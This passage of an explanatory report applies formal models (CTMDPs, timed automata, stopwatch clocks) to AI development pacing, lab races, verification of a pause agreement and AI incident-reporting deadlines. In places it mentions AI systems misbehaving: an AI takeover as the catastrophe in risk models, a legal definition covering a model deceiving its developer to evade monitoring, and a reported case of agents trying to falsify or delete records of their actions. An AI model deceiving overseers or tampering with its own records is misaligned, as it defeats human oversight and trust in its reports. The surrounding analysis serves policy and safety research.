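A lab runs a risk of 5.9% if it upgrades after one month on average, and 13.6% if it takes ten months. Slowing down increases the risk here because the lab spends longer with a dangerous system and the upgrade is just as risky. A slower pace can reduce the risk only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as safety research.

### When the best choice depends on the time left

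In an MDP without a time limit, the best policy for reaching a target can always take the same action in the same state. A deadline changes this. Take a developer who wants a safe outcome before a less careful rival catches up, and who has two options. The gamble leads, at rate 1 per year, to safety or to ruin with equal chance. The careful route always leads to safety, but through two stages, each with rate 1. With $t$ years left, the probabilities of reaching safety in time are

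$$\text{gamble: }\tfrac12\left(1-e^{-t}\right),\qquad \text{careful: }1-(1+t)\,e^{-t}.$$

If the developer must choose at the start and keep that choice until the next move, the gamble is better when $e^t<1+2t$, which holds when less than about 1.256 years remain.

The answer is different if the developer can switch at any moment. Both options have the same rate, so only their destinations matter. If a move occurs with $t$ years remaining, the gamble leads to safety with probability 1/2, while the careful route leads to the second stage, from which the developer reaches safety in time with probability $1-e^{-t}$. The gamble is better only when $1-e^{-t}<1/2$, or $t<\ln 2\approx 0.693$ years. The best policy is to start carefully and switch to the gamble if the first stage is still unfinished when 0.693 years remain.

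| Years left at the start | Gamble | Careful route | Best policy with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.7% | 9.0% | 19.7% |
| 1 | 31.6% | 26.4% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 59.4% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 80.1% | 81.0% |

With one year left, a developer who cannot switch starts by gambling, while one who can switch starts with the careful route.

Verification researchers call a choice *early* when the action stays fixed after entering a state, and *late* when it can change during the wait. Song and colleagues' probability formula corresponds to early choice. *On Decidability of Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2020) allows late choice. Late choice suits a lab that can move its chips between uses within days, while early choice suits a commitment such as a treaty with no exit clause. A modeller should decide which applies before choosing a method, because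 uniformisation can change the problem under early choice. Each tick that leaves the system in the same state would count as a new entry, and so as a new chance to decide.

The example also depends heavily on what counts as failure. The developer gambles because missing the deadline is as bad as ruin in this calculation. Someone who wanted only to avoid ruin would take the careful route every time and face no risk of it. People who disagree about whether to race a rival may agree on every rate in such a model and differ only on how bad it is to come second.

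### Long-run questions and questions with a deadline

Many questions about a CTMDP are no harder than questions about an MDP. To work out whether the system ever reaches a state, an analyst can ignore the waits and use only the probabilities of the next moves. To work out an expected time, the analyst can use an ordinary MDP in which each visit to a state has a cost equal to the average wait there (one divided by the total rate of leaving). Guck, Hatefi and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Timed and Long-Run Objectives for Markov Automata*, prove such reductions for expected times and long-run averages in Markov automata, where decisions are immediate and random waits are separate moves.

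*Time-bounded reachability*, the probability of reaching a target within a given time, does not reduce in this way. It depends on the whole distribution of the waits, and the best action can change as time runs out. Guck and colleagues therefore divide time into small steps of length $\delta$ and allow at most one move per step. If the system leaves each state at a rate of at most $\lambda$, the chance of two or more moves in one step is at most $(\lambda\delta)^2/2$, so the error over a period $T$ is at most $\lambda^2T\delta/2$. With one year left in the example above, ten steps give 33.0% instead of 33.5%, which is within the guaranteed five percentage points.

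Mixing fast and slow events increases the computation far more here than it did with uniformisation. If some moves take a day on average and the question covers a century, guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point with this bound takes about 67 billion steps, though better methods need fewer.

If a regulator requires a probability above some threshold and the true value equals the threshold, an approximation cannot settle whether the requirement is met, however many digits it has. An exact procedure exists for a CTMC. In a CTMDP, the answer also depends on the times at which the best policy switches, and these can be awkward numbers. In the example, the exact value with one year left is $1-(2.5-\ln 2)/e$. Majumdar and colleagues proved in 2020 that the exact question is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is an unproved statement in number theory about how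 numbers and their exponentials can be related. They also showed that a procedure that did not rely on it would solve the bounded continuous Skolem problem, which asks whether the solution of a system of linear differential equations crosses zero within a given interval. Each switch of an optimal policy is a crossing of this kind.

That was the position in 2020. The better-known Skolem problem, which is related but not the same, is to decide whether a sequence in which each term is a fixed combination of earlier ones ever contains a zero. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) reports that this discrete problem is decidable only in special cases, and *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (September 2026) still lists it as open. This hardly matters for risk estimates, since nobody knows the rates well enough for an exact tie to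 mean anything.

### Eighteen months and a 75% risk

The economist Li Gan has built the most detailed of the pacing models. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the model covers the time between an AI that fully automates coding and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A lab divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger models and safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Gan measures capability by an index $F$ that rises from 0 to 1. The hazard of a catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of control over AI, is

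$$\lambda(t)=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

The term $h(F)$ is the state hazard. The step hazard is $k(F)$ per unit of capability, and multiplying it by the speed $\dot F$ gives its rate per month. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge $S$, which reduces both hazards. Adding $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to $S$ halves them from then on.

The main numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. The group assumes that this period lasts 1.5 years at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover. The chance falls to about 40% under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example", not as forecasts. Converted in the same way as Ord's estimates, 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard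 (the rate added up over the whole period) of $\ln4\approx1.386$, and 40% to about 0.511.

Gan also assumes that the total hazard of 1.386 is spread unevenly over time. The hazard starts at 0.0047 a month and ends at 1.20, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so Gan works backwards from the 40%. The calculation treats the safety-case regime as a twelve-month pause at the very start, during which computing power does not grow and safety research continues at its usual share of 5%. The pause adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard. For the total to be 0.511, the knowledge gained must cut the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, which requires each month of research to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. However, the AI Futures Project describes a cap on risk throughout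 the period rather than a pause, and companies could also meet that cap by using safer but less efficient methods. The 8.3% is therefore the least well-supported number in the model, and every result below depends on it.

### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the whole industry's monthly hazard at or below 0.0492, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and to delay each level of capability by no more than twelve months compared with development at full speed. The delay is limited because a foreign rival could overtake if it were longer.

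Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so the research needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months before the deadline. If the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 times Gan's fitted value, the research needs more than 30 months, and no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

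The lab can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. It puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the research on that path takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the lab can use the rest for safety. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't settle whether the lab can keep both promises.

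At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the service. Gan's model has no budget, so it doesn't show how a lab without customers would pay for its chips. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, 7.5 months of safety research at the start are enough to keep the risk at about 8%, and the five-year loss is only 4.1%.

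The ceiling alone protects against catastrophe much less than it seems to. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. The risk under Gan's policy is lower because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period. A limit on cumulative hazard would cap the total risk directly.

Gan treats the unknown productivity as an open choice, in the sense used for MDPs, and requires the promises to hold for every value the regulator cannot rule out. A regulator who cannot rule out very low values can therefore promise nothing, however unlikely those values are.

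### Pausing early or late

A pause reduces the risk if the knowledge gained is worth more than the exposure while waiting. Let $A$ be the cumulative hazard still ahead, $m$ the knowledge gained per month and $w$ the state hazard of the current model. If the lab later continues along the same path, a short pause saves

$$mA-w$$

of cumulative hazard per month. At the start of Gan's scenario this is $0.0861\times1.386-0.0024\approx0.117$. By month 15.9 it has fallen to zero, since the current model is now dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

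This favours pausing early, but the AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research. Gan tests that idea by letting safety research become three times as productive over the period, and finds that the best time to start a one-year pause is still the beginning. If half of all early knowledge also becomes useless as capability grows, the best time to start moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then only lowers the risk to 27%, from 30% for an immediate pause. So the disagreement is partly about whether what researchers learn from today's models will apply to much stronger ones.

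When safety research achieves nothing, a constant limit on capability research raises the total risk, as in the small example with the 5% step. A pause can still help in that case, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the lab then passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start without any safety progress lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. This result assumes that an advance has the same step hazard however fast the lab makes it. Many people who worry about pauses fear this kind of sudden catch-up, and the result could reverse if rapid advances are more dangerous.

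The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers a different background risk, which is that people alive today will die of other causes if they wait too long for the medical advances that a successful superintelligence could bring. The paper counts only these people's interests. Suppose they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with a successful one. Launching at once then increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below about 97%.

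The case for waiting comes from safety progress. If the risk at launch falls at a relative rate $g$ per year, comparing the gain from one more year with the deaths during it gives a risk level at which to launch,

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+g},$$

where $m_0=1/40$ and $m_1=1/1400$ are the yearly death rates before and after. If the risk falls by 10% a year, $p^*$ is about 19%, so a world that starts at 50% should wait about nine years. If it falls by half each year, the wait is about four years. If it falls by only 1% a year, it is better to launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little. Bostrom finds the same pattern, in which moderately slow progress justifies the longest delays.

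In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up sharply once the finished system can be studied, and later slows again. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. Bostrom then adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. This makes the problem a POMDP with seven possible starting risks, and the solution is to launch early after repeated passes and late after failures.

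Bostrom's conclusions depend on counting only existing people. Someone who gives weight to all future generations would see a catastrophe as a far greater loss and a delay as a small one, and could accept a much longer wait.

### What a finite version keeps and loses

None of these pacing models is strictly a CTMDP. In Gan's model, capability and safety knowledge vary continuously, the lab can divide its computing power in any proportion, and the effect of a given division changes over time as computing power grows. Only the catastrophe is random. Until it happens, the model follows differential equations, so it is closer to the hybrid automata in the family tree.

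A modeller can approximate it by a finite CTMDP. One might divide capability into 20 levels that each take 0.9 months at full speed, safety knowledge into 50 levels, and the growth of computing power into 30. This gives 30,000 states, plus the end states. The actions can be a short list of ways to divide computing power. The state hazard becomes a rate of moving to Catastrophe, and the step hazard becomes the share of upgrades that end there. The modeller can easily enforce Gan's ceiling by deleting, in each state, every action whose hazard exceeds it. If a state has no actions left, a lab in that state cannot comply.

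The timing changes more. In Gan's model, the full-speed path takes exactly 18 months. With 20 exponential waits, the average is still 18 months, but the standard deviation is four months. With 100 levels, the standard deviation is 1.8 months. Real development times are also uncertain, but the amount of uncertainty in this model depends on how many levels the modeller chose, not on evidence.

Gan's deadline also can no longer be guaranteed, because exponential waiting times have no upper limit. With the finite CTMDP, we can compute only the probability of meeting the deadline and the policy that maximizes that probability.

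### Several labs that share one hazard

In the models so far, one decision-maker sets the pace of AI development. When there are several, each one's best pace depends on what the others do, so the problem can't be solved by minimizing or maximizing a single quantity. Economists instead look for an *equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no one can do better by changing only their own policy. A model can have several equilibria with very different risks.

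In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to research on stronger models. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If all labs follow a common rule, one more month of delay is worthwhile when it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which offsets the cost of receiving profits a month later. A lab that is racing the others needs a reduction of about 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed causes, which raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 points, and the prospect of losing the market to a rival adds another 7.5.

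In equilibrium, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk. The shared rule that is best for the labs themselves would stretch development to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. If the rule could delay development by at most a year, the risk would still be 47%.

The speed of the race is not a prediction, however, because Gan chose the strength of the competition so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, as in the full-speed scenario. Gan found that impatience and the shared hazard alone could not explain such a race. Competition for the market accounts for 91% of the extra risk if one removes it before the other cause, but 39% if one removes it after. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%.

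One lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model each lab has the same reason to race as before.

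In Gan's model, each lab chooses one constant share at the outset, so none can respond to what another does later. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is above it. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks as its rival's grows. The two capabilities and the threshold make up the state, and all three are continuous, so a finite CTMDP can't represent this game either.

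Some invented figures show how the game works. At full speed, a firm's own development raises its profit by 20% a year, and its rival's lowers it by 10%. The firms discount future profits at 30% a year. The threshold rises at half of full speed, and the hazard above it is 7.5% a year. Both firms start level on the threshold, and each either keeps pace with it or races forever. The first firm's payoff, in years of current profit, is then:

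| First firm | Rival keeps pace | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps pace | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Races | 4.4 | 3.6 |

If each firm could choose only once, both would race, since racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. But both would be better off if they kept pace together. They can sustain this when they can watch and respond to each other, if each keeps pace as long as the other does and races forever after any departure. A firm that breaks away then gets 3.6 instead of 4.0. Racing from the start is also an equilibrium, so the same two firms facing the same risk may end up in either.

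In this game, greater danger makes restraint easier. With these figures, a hazard below 5% a year is too small to make either firm slow down. Between 5% and 10%, both outcomes are possible. Above 10%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two rivals decide when to deploy a powerful AI, the first to succeed takes almost everything, and a failure ruins both no matter who caused it. The loss from ruin appears in the payoffs from both going first and going second, so it cancels when a player compares them, and making the catastrophe worse does not delay deployment.

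The two models differ in what holding back can achieve. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy anyway, so holding back gives up the prize without preventing the disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, holding back can keep the rival from racing, and the firm in second place still earns a profit. Tan's assumptions fit a race with a decisive winner, while Fudenberg and Koh's fit a market where several companies keep selling. Tan suggests changing the payoffs by making developers liable for the damage or by sharing the winner's prize.

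Restraint also depends on how soon a firm can detect that its rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that keep new models internal for a fixed time. In the example with a 7.5% hazard, a firm that races in secret gains on its rival until its first faster model appears. Keeping pace together remains an equilibrium only if the delay before models appear is shorter than about two years and eight months. With a hazard of 5% a year, any delay would rule out this equilibrium.

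## Checking a pause agreement against the clock

Secret progress also threatens agreements between countries. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors who count chips and audit data centres. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how much time each country would have to respond if the other secretly continued, and under what conditions that would be enough time for both to accept a pause voluntarily.

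The paper takes its model of capability and hazard from Gan's work on pacing and adds a second country, six months behind the first. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would catch up in twelve months. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Catching up takes longer than the lag because, at the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes.

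During a pause that both countries respect, the gap in capability stays the same. Their computing power keeps growing, however, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

Gan combines these times with a game in which inspectors discover cheating at random moments. Both countries pay for the monitoring, which sets the average rate of discovery. In the game's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, keeping the chance at 32% requires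 more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while a one-month delay in restarting shortens it to 14.8 months.

The threat to restart must also be credible. Gan's payoffs are based on milder risks than the scenario behind the model, in which a race begun at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With that risk, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart. Cooperation then becomes possible only at month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and stays possible until month 10.4.

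In Gan's model, capability follows differential equations and the wait for a discovery is exponential, with no upper limit, so the model is not a timed automaton. At the 32% threshold, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time if someone tried it. A government may want the stronger guarantee that no breakout can succeed as long as the inspectors keep to their schedule. Gan's paper contains the timing condition for this guarantee. The leader keeps its lead if detection and response together take less time than the follower needs to catch up, or if the pause ends before the follower catches up. With a timed automaton, one can check this condition against every possible order and timing of events.

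### A pause as a timed automaton

Arcile and André (2022), in *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security*, give the standard definition. A timed automaton has a finite set of *locations*, which are situations such as "paused", and moves between them. It also has:

- *Clocks*: variables that start at zero and all increase at the same speed.
- *Guards*: conditions on clocks that permit a move, such as "at least 6 months have passed". A guard never forces a move.
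- *Resets*: instructions that set chosen clocks back to zero when a move happens.
- *Invariants*: conditions on clocks that must hold for as long as the automaton stays in a location. When time is about to break an invariant, the automaton has to leave.

Formally, a move is a tuple $(\ell, g, a, R, \ell')$. The move named $a$ goes from location $\ell$ to location $\ell'$ if the guard $g$ holds, and it resets the clocks in $R$. Guards and invariants compare clocks with whole numbers. The state consists of the location and the exact reading of every clock. A run alternates between letting time pass in a location and making moves, which take no time.

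Suppose an agreement requires inspections at most three months apart. Analysing the results takes at most one month, and responding to a violation takes at most another month. A secret programme needs at least six months to break out, meaning to reach the frozen frontier. All four numbers are invented. The model needs two clocks, $b$ for the age of the secret programme and $c$ for the time since the last inspection or the start of the current step.

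| Location | Invariant | Moves | Possible clock readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | $c\le3$ | inspect: reset $c$ and stay; cheat: reset $b$, go to Hidden | $0\le c\le3$ |
| Hidden | $c\le3$ | inspect: reset $c$, go to Analysis | $0\le b\le c\le3$ |
| Analysis | $c\le1$ | report: reset $c$, go to Response | $0\le c\le1,\ c\le b\le c+3$ |
| Response | $c\le1$ | respond: go to Answered | $0\le c\le1,\ c\le b\le c+4$ |

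Hidden, Analysis and Response also each have a move to Breakout, with the guard $b\ge6$. In the worst case, the programme starts just after an inspection. Counting from that start, the next inspection comes at three months, the analysis ends at four and the response ends at five. Clock $b$ therefore never passes 5, and Breakout is unreachable. The argument uses no averages or probabilities, so it holds whatever starting date the cheat chooses.

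The model assumes that every inspection finds the programme, even if the programme began only the day before. If one inspection can miss it but the next cannot, the response may take eight months and Breakout becomes reachable. To prevent this, inspections would have to be less than two months apart. If any number of inspections in a row can miss the programme, no inspection schedule can guarantee that Breakout is unreachable.

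### Faster breakouts

Instead of fixed numbers, the modeller can write $I$ for the longest gap between inspections, $A$ and $R$ for the longest analysis and response, and $B$ for the shortest breakout. The result is a *parametric* timed automaton, and the guarantee holds exactly when

$$I+A+R<B.$$

The inequality is strict because if both sides are equal, the breakout can happen at the same moment as the response. IMITATOR, a program that Arcile and André describe, computes conditions of this kind, but it cannot succeed on every model. Alur, Henzinger and Vardi proved in 1993 that no algorithm can decide, for every parametric timed automaton, whether some parameter values make a given location reachable.

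Only the sum on the left matters, so a negotiator can allow an extra month between inspections if the analysis takes a month less. With a six-month breakout, the schedule has a month to spare. If better chips or algorithms cut the breakout to five months, the guarantee no longer holds, even though nobody has broken the agreement and the inspectors work as fast as before.

Gan's catch-up times show how easily this could happen. The table gives how many months a follower needs to catch up, depending on when it starts cheating and how it has kept pace so far. The follower always begins six months behind.

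| How the follower keeps pace | Starts at once | Starts in month 12 | Starts in month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% through spreading ideas (main case) | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| 61% through spreading ideas | 9.1 | 5.91 | 3.55 |
| 41% through spreading ideas | 7.6 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Own research with as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

The five-month schedule is fast enough at all three dates in the main case, but too slow from the first day in the last row. By month 24 in that row, analysis and response alone could take longer than the breakout, so even daily inspections would not help.

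In the main case, the catch-up time falls to five months just before month 28. If the pause lasts 36 months, a programme that starts after month 31.8 is harmless again, because the leader restarts on schedule before the follower catches up. That leaves about four months in which a programme could start and succeed. Inspecting every two months instead of three would prevent this, because the response would then take at most four months, and the catch-up time during that period is at least about 4.2 months.

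A timed automaton can include this decline only in steps, because its guards contain fixed numbers. The modeller adds a clock that measures the time since the pause began and gives the cheating move several versions, each with its own breakout time. Each version must use the shortest breakout time in its period, rounded down, so that the checker doesn't miss a possible breakout. Rounding down to whole months turns 5.74 into 5, and the checker would then report a breakout that Gan's figures rule out. Rounding down to tenths of a month avoids this false alarm.

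At month 24, the five-month inspection schedule still guarantees a timely response in the automaton's main case, but in Gan's game the countries have already stopped paying for the monitoring they need. The automaton takes the inspections as given and has no payoffs, so it cannot show whether anyone would agree to them. If discoveries are random, catching 99% of breakouts within 12 months requires inspectors to find a violation within 2.6 months on average. At Gan's prices, that would cost each country about seven times what it gains from the pause. Regular inspections avoid the long gaps that random ones sometimes leave, but Gan does not estimate their price.

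The name "Breakout" is also debatable. In Gan's main case, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader if nobody responds. But the leader restarts in month 36 and is still the first to build an AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. Overtaking is a disaster only if a temporary lead is decisive, for instance because the follower can use it as a weapon.

### Regions and zones

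Rajeev Alur and David Dill, who introduced timed automata in the early 1990s, found a way to group the infinitely many clock readings into finitely many cases, called *regions*. Two sets of readings belong to the same region if they agree on three points:

- the whole-number part of each clock, or the fact that the clock has passed the largest number in any condition on it
- which clocks show exactly a whole number
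- the order of the clocks' fractional parts

For example, $c=1.4,\ b=2.7$ and $c=1.1,\ b=2.9$ are in the same region. Both satisfy the same guards now, and in both $b$ will reach 3 before $c$ reaches 2. The readings $c=1.7,\ b=2.4$ are in a different region because $c$ will reach 2 before $b$ reaches 3. States with the same location and region can make the same moves, now and later, so a program can treat them as a single state and search the resulting graph as it would an LTS.

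With $n$ clocks and $c_x$ as the largest number in the conditions on clock $x$, each location has at most

$$n!\cdot 2^n\cdot\prod_x(2c_x+2)$$

regions. For the pause agreement, with limits of 6 and 3 months, this gives 896. In days instead of months the same agreement has up to 527,072. Mixing short and long limits is worse. If a company must react to an alert within 30 minutes and file a legal report within 15 days, or 21,600 minutes, the bound is 21,428,192 regions per location.

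Most programs therefore work with *zones*, which are sets of clock readings defined by limits on the clocks and on the differences between them. The last column of the table for the pause agreement lists zones. One zone per location covers everything that can happen before a breakout or a response, so four zones replace hundreds of regions. There are still four if the modeller switches from months to minutes. UPPAAL, the model checker that Arcile and André found most often in the work they surveyed, uses zones.

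Checking a timed automaton can still be slow, even with zones. Alur and Dill proved that reachability in timed automata is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every model, as is also the case with linear temporal logic. Extra clocks and larger numbers can each make the check slower.

*Language inclusion* is the question of whether every timed sequence of events that one automaton allows is also possible in another. A diplomat might ask this about a draft inspection protocol and an existing treaty. Alur and Dill proved that the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it in every case. A common way around this is to write the treaty as an observer, an automaton that follows the events and moves to a "violated" location when they break a rule. If each event leaves the observer only one possible move, the protocol can be checked by testing whether the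 "violated" location is reachable.

### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

The numbers in the pause example were invented, but AI laws already contain real ones. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act has its own rules for "high-risk" AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 73* page gives their current form.

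| Rule | The clock starts when | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| California, general | the developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | the developer discovers that risk | 24 hours |
| EU, general | the provider (or deployer) becomes aware of the incident | 15 days |
| EU, death of a person | the provider (or deployer) becomes aware of the incident | 10 days |
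| EU, widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | the provider (or deployer) becomes aware of the incident | 2 days |
| EU, measures by the authority | the authority receives the report | 7 days |

The Californian law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The European date is less clear because an amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses of AI listed in Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which the postponed sections define. Its reporting deadlines will therefore presumably have no effect for the Annex III uses before that date.

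A company might need up to two days to assess an incident, eight to investigate it and three to approve a report. Its report would be ready within 13 days, which meets both general limits but none of the shorter ones. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so the company could send one straight after the assessment and meet all the European limits. To report an imminent danger on time in California, it would have to cut the assessment to one day.

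A modeller should model the company's real procedure and add a location Late, which the automaton can enter once the clock passes the legal limit. Writing the limit as an invariant would assume that the company obeys it. This matters when an incident gets worse. Suppose a company has known about a serious injury for 12 days when the victim dies. The limit falls from 15 days to 10, which have already passed. If the 10-day limit is an invariant of the location for fatal incidents, no run can enter that location with the clock at 12, so the model excludes the death instead of the late report.

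Article 73 also leaves unclear when the ten days start. They run from when the company becomes aware of "the serious incident", which could mean the injury or the death. If it means the death, the clock restarts and the company still has time to report. A lawyer has to settle this before the modeller can decide where to reset the clock.

Other rules need more than one clock. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* describes it, the provider's duties pass to the deployer, the organisation using the system, if the provider does not answer within 24 hours. If the two-day clock has been running since the deployer found the problem, the deployer then has at most a day left. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes the EU's cybersecurity directive NIS2, which requires a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and usually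 a final report within a month of the notification. The model therefore needs a clock reset when the notification is made.

Added together, the limits mean that at most 22 days may pass between a European provider becoming aware of an incident and the authority taking measures, or nine if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports but sets no deadline, so the time until the state acts has no upper limit. Neither law limits how long a company may take to notice an incident, so a model checker would find runs in which everyone complies and the authorities learn of an incident years after it happened.

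### Clocks that can be stopped

All these deadlines run without interruption, so ordinary clocks can measure them. Some laws limit a total instead. EU Regulation 561 allows lorry drivers at most 56 hours of driving a week, spread over many trips. A clock that starts on Monday also counts the rests, and one that restarts with each trip leaves out the earlier trips. The model needs a *stopwatch*, which keeps its reading during a rest and continues from there. An AI agreement would also require a stopwatch if it limited large training runs to a total of 200 hours per quarter, whereas an ordinary clock is enough to check that no single run lasts longer than 200 hours.

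*Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law* (Müller and Joosten, 2023) cites a proof that a single stopwatch is enough to make reachability undecidable if time is continuous. To avoid this, its model of Regulation 561 counts time in whole minutes, as the regulation does, and stops each stopwatch at a maximum value. The model then has finitely many states, so an algorithm can decide whether a driver's record is legal or whether any legal record exists.

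The time needed to check one record is proportional to its length and to $t^c$, where $c$ is the number of stopwatches and $t$ is the largest of their maximums. If that maximum is 56 hours, or 3,360 minutes, two stopwatches give a factor of about 11 million and three give about 38 billion. The automaton for Regulation 561 has about a dozen stopwatches, plus counters, so the bound does not guarantee a practical running time. Müller and Joosten show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general. The growth can be even worse without stopwatches, since a direct translation of the 56-hour rule alone into the usual logic for sequences of events has more than $10^{2784}$ parts.

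Formalising the regulation also revealed loopholes. A driver must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, but may split it into a part of at least 15 minutes and a part of at least 30. Someone who alternates between two minutes of driving and two minutes of rest for nine hours drives for exactly four and a half hours without breaking this rule or a later one against one-minute rests. Developers could evade a limit on total training time in similar ways, for example by splitting one large run into many that are each too small to count.

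### How firm the bounds are

AI scenarios rarely have the firm time limits that timed automata require. A limit set by a rule holds only if people obey it. In the pause example, a single step without an upper limit, such as a response that politicians can delay indefinitely, makes Breakout reachable. Rules can also be imprecise about timing. Article 73 requires a report "immediately" once the provider has established that its system probably caused the incident, and gives a number only for the final deadline.

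Even when a legal clock starts can be uncertain. Brömme recalls that in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigators found that OpenAI's agents had tried to falsify or delete records of what they did. A company that relies on such records may become aware of an incident late, or the date it became aware may be open to dispute.

The breakout time is the weakest number in the pause example, because it has to be a minimum. Gan's twelve months is an illustrative input, not an estimate of any real country's breakout time, and the catch-up times in the table range from 1.22 to 12 months. A minimum low enough to cover every row would rule out any schedule that allows two months for analysis and response. Inspectors may not be able to speed up enough to compensate. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare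 because the openness it requires can itself threaten a country's security.

The objection is weaker when the checker finds a breakout. If the agreed schedule allows five months and a breakout in four is plausible, cheating could succeed even if every inspector is on time. The schedule is then inadequate, and showing this doesn't require proof that four months is the true minimum. Comparing a company's procedure with the law doesn't depend on forecasts about AI, because the numbers come from the legal text and the company's own rules.

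An uncertain minimum can also be useful if an analyst can attach a probability to it. An analyst who is 80% confident that a breakout takes more than five months can be at least 80% confident that the five-month schedule works, if the inspectors keep to it and miss nothing.

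## One alert procedure modelled in four formalisms

A company that has to stop its own AI agents faces the same problem as the inspectors, but on a timescale of minutes. OpenAI has published a rule for such cases that is simple enough to model in all four formalisms. The results range from harm being impossible to harm having a probability of nearly one half.

### The 30-minute rule

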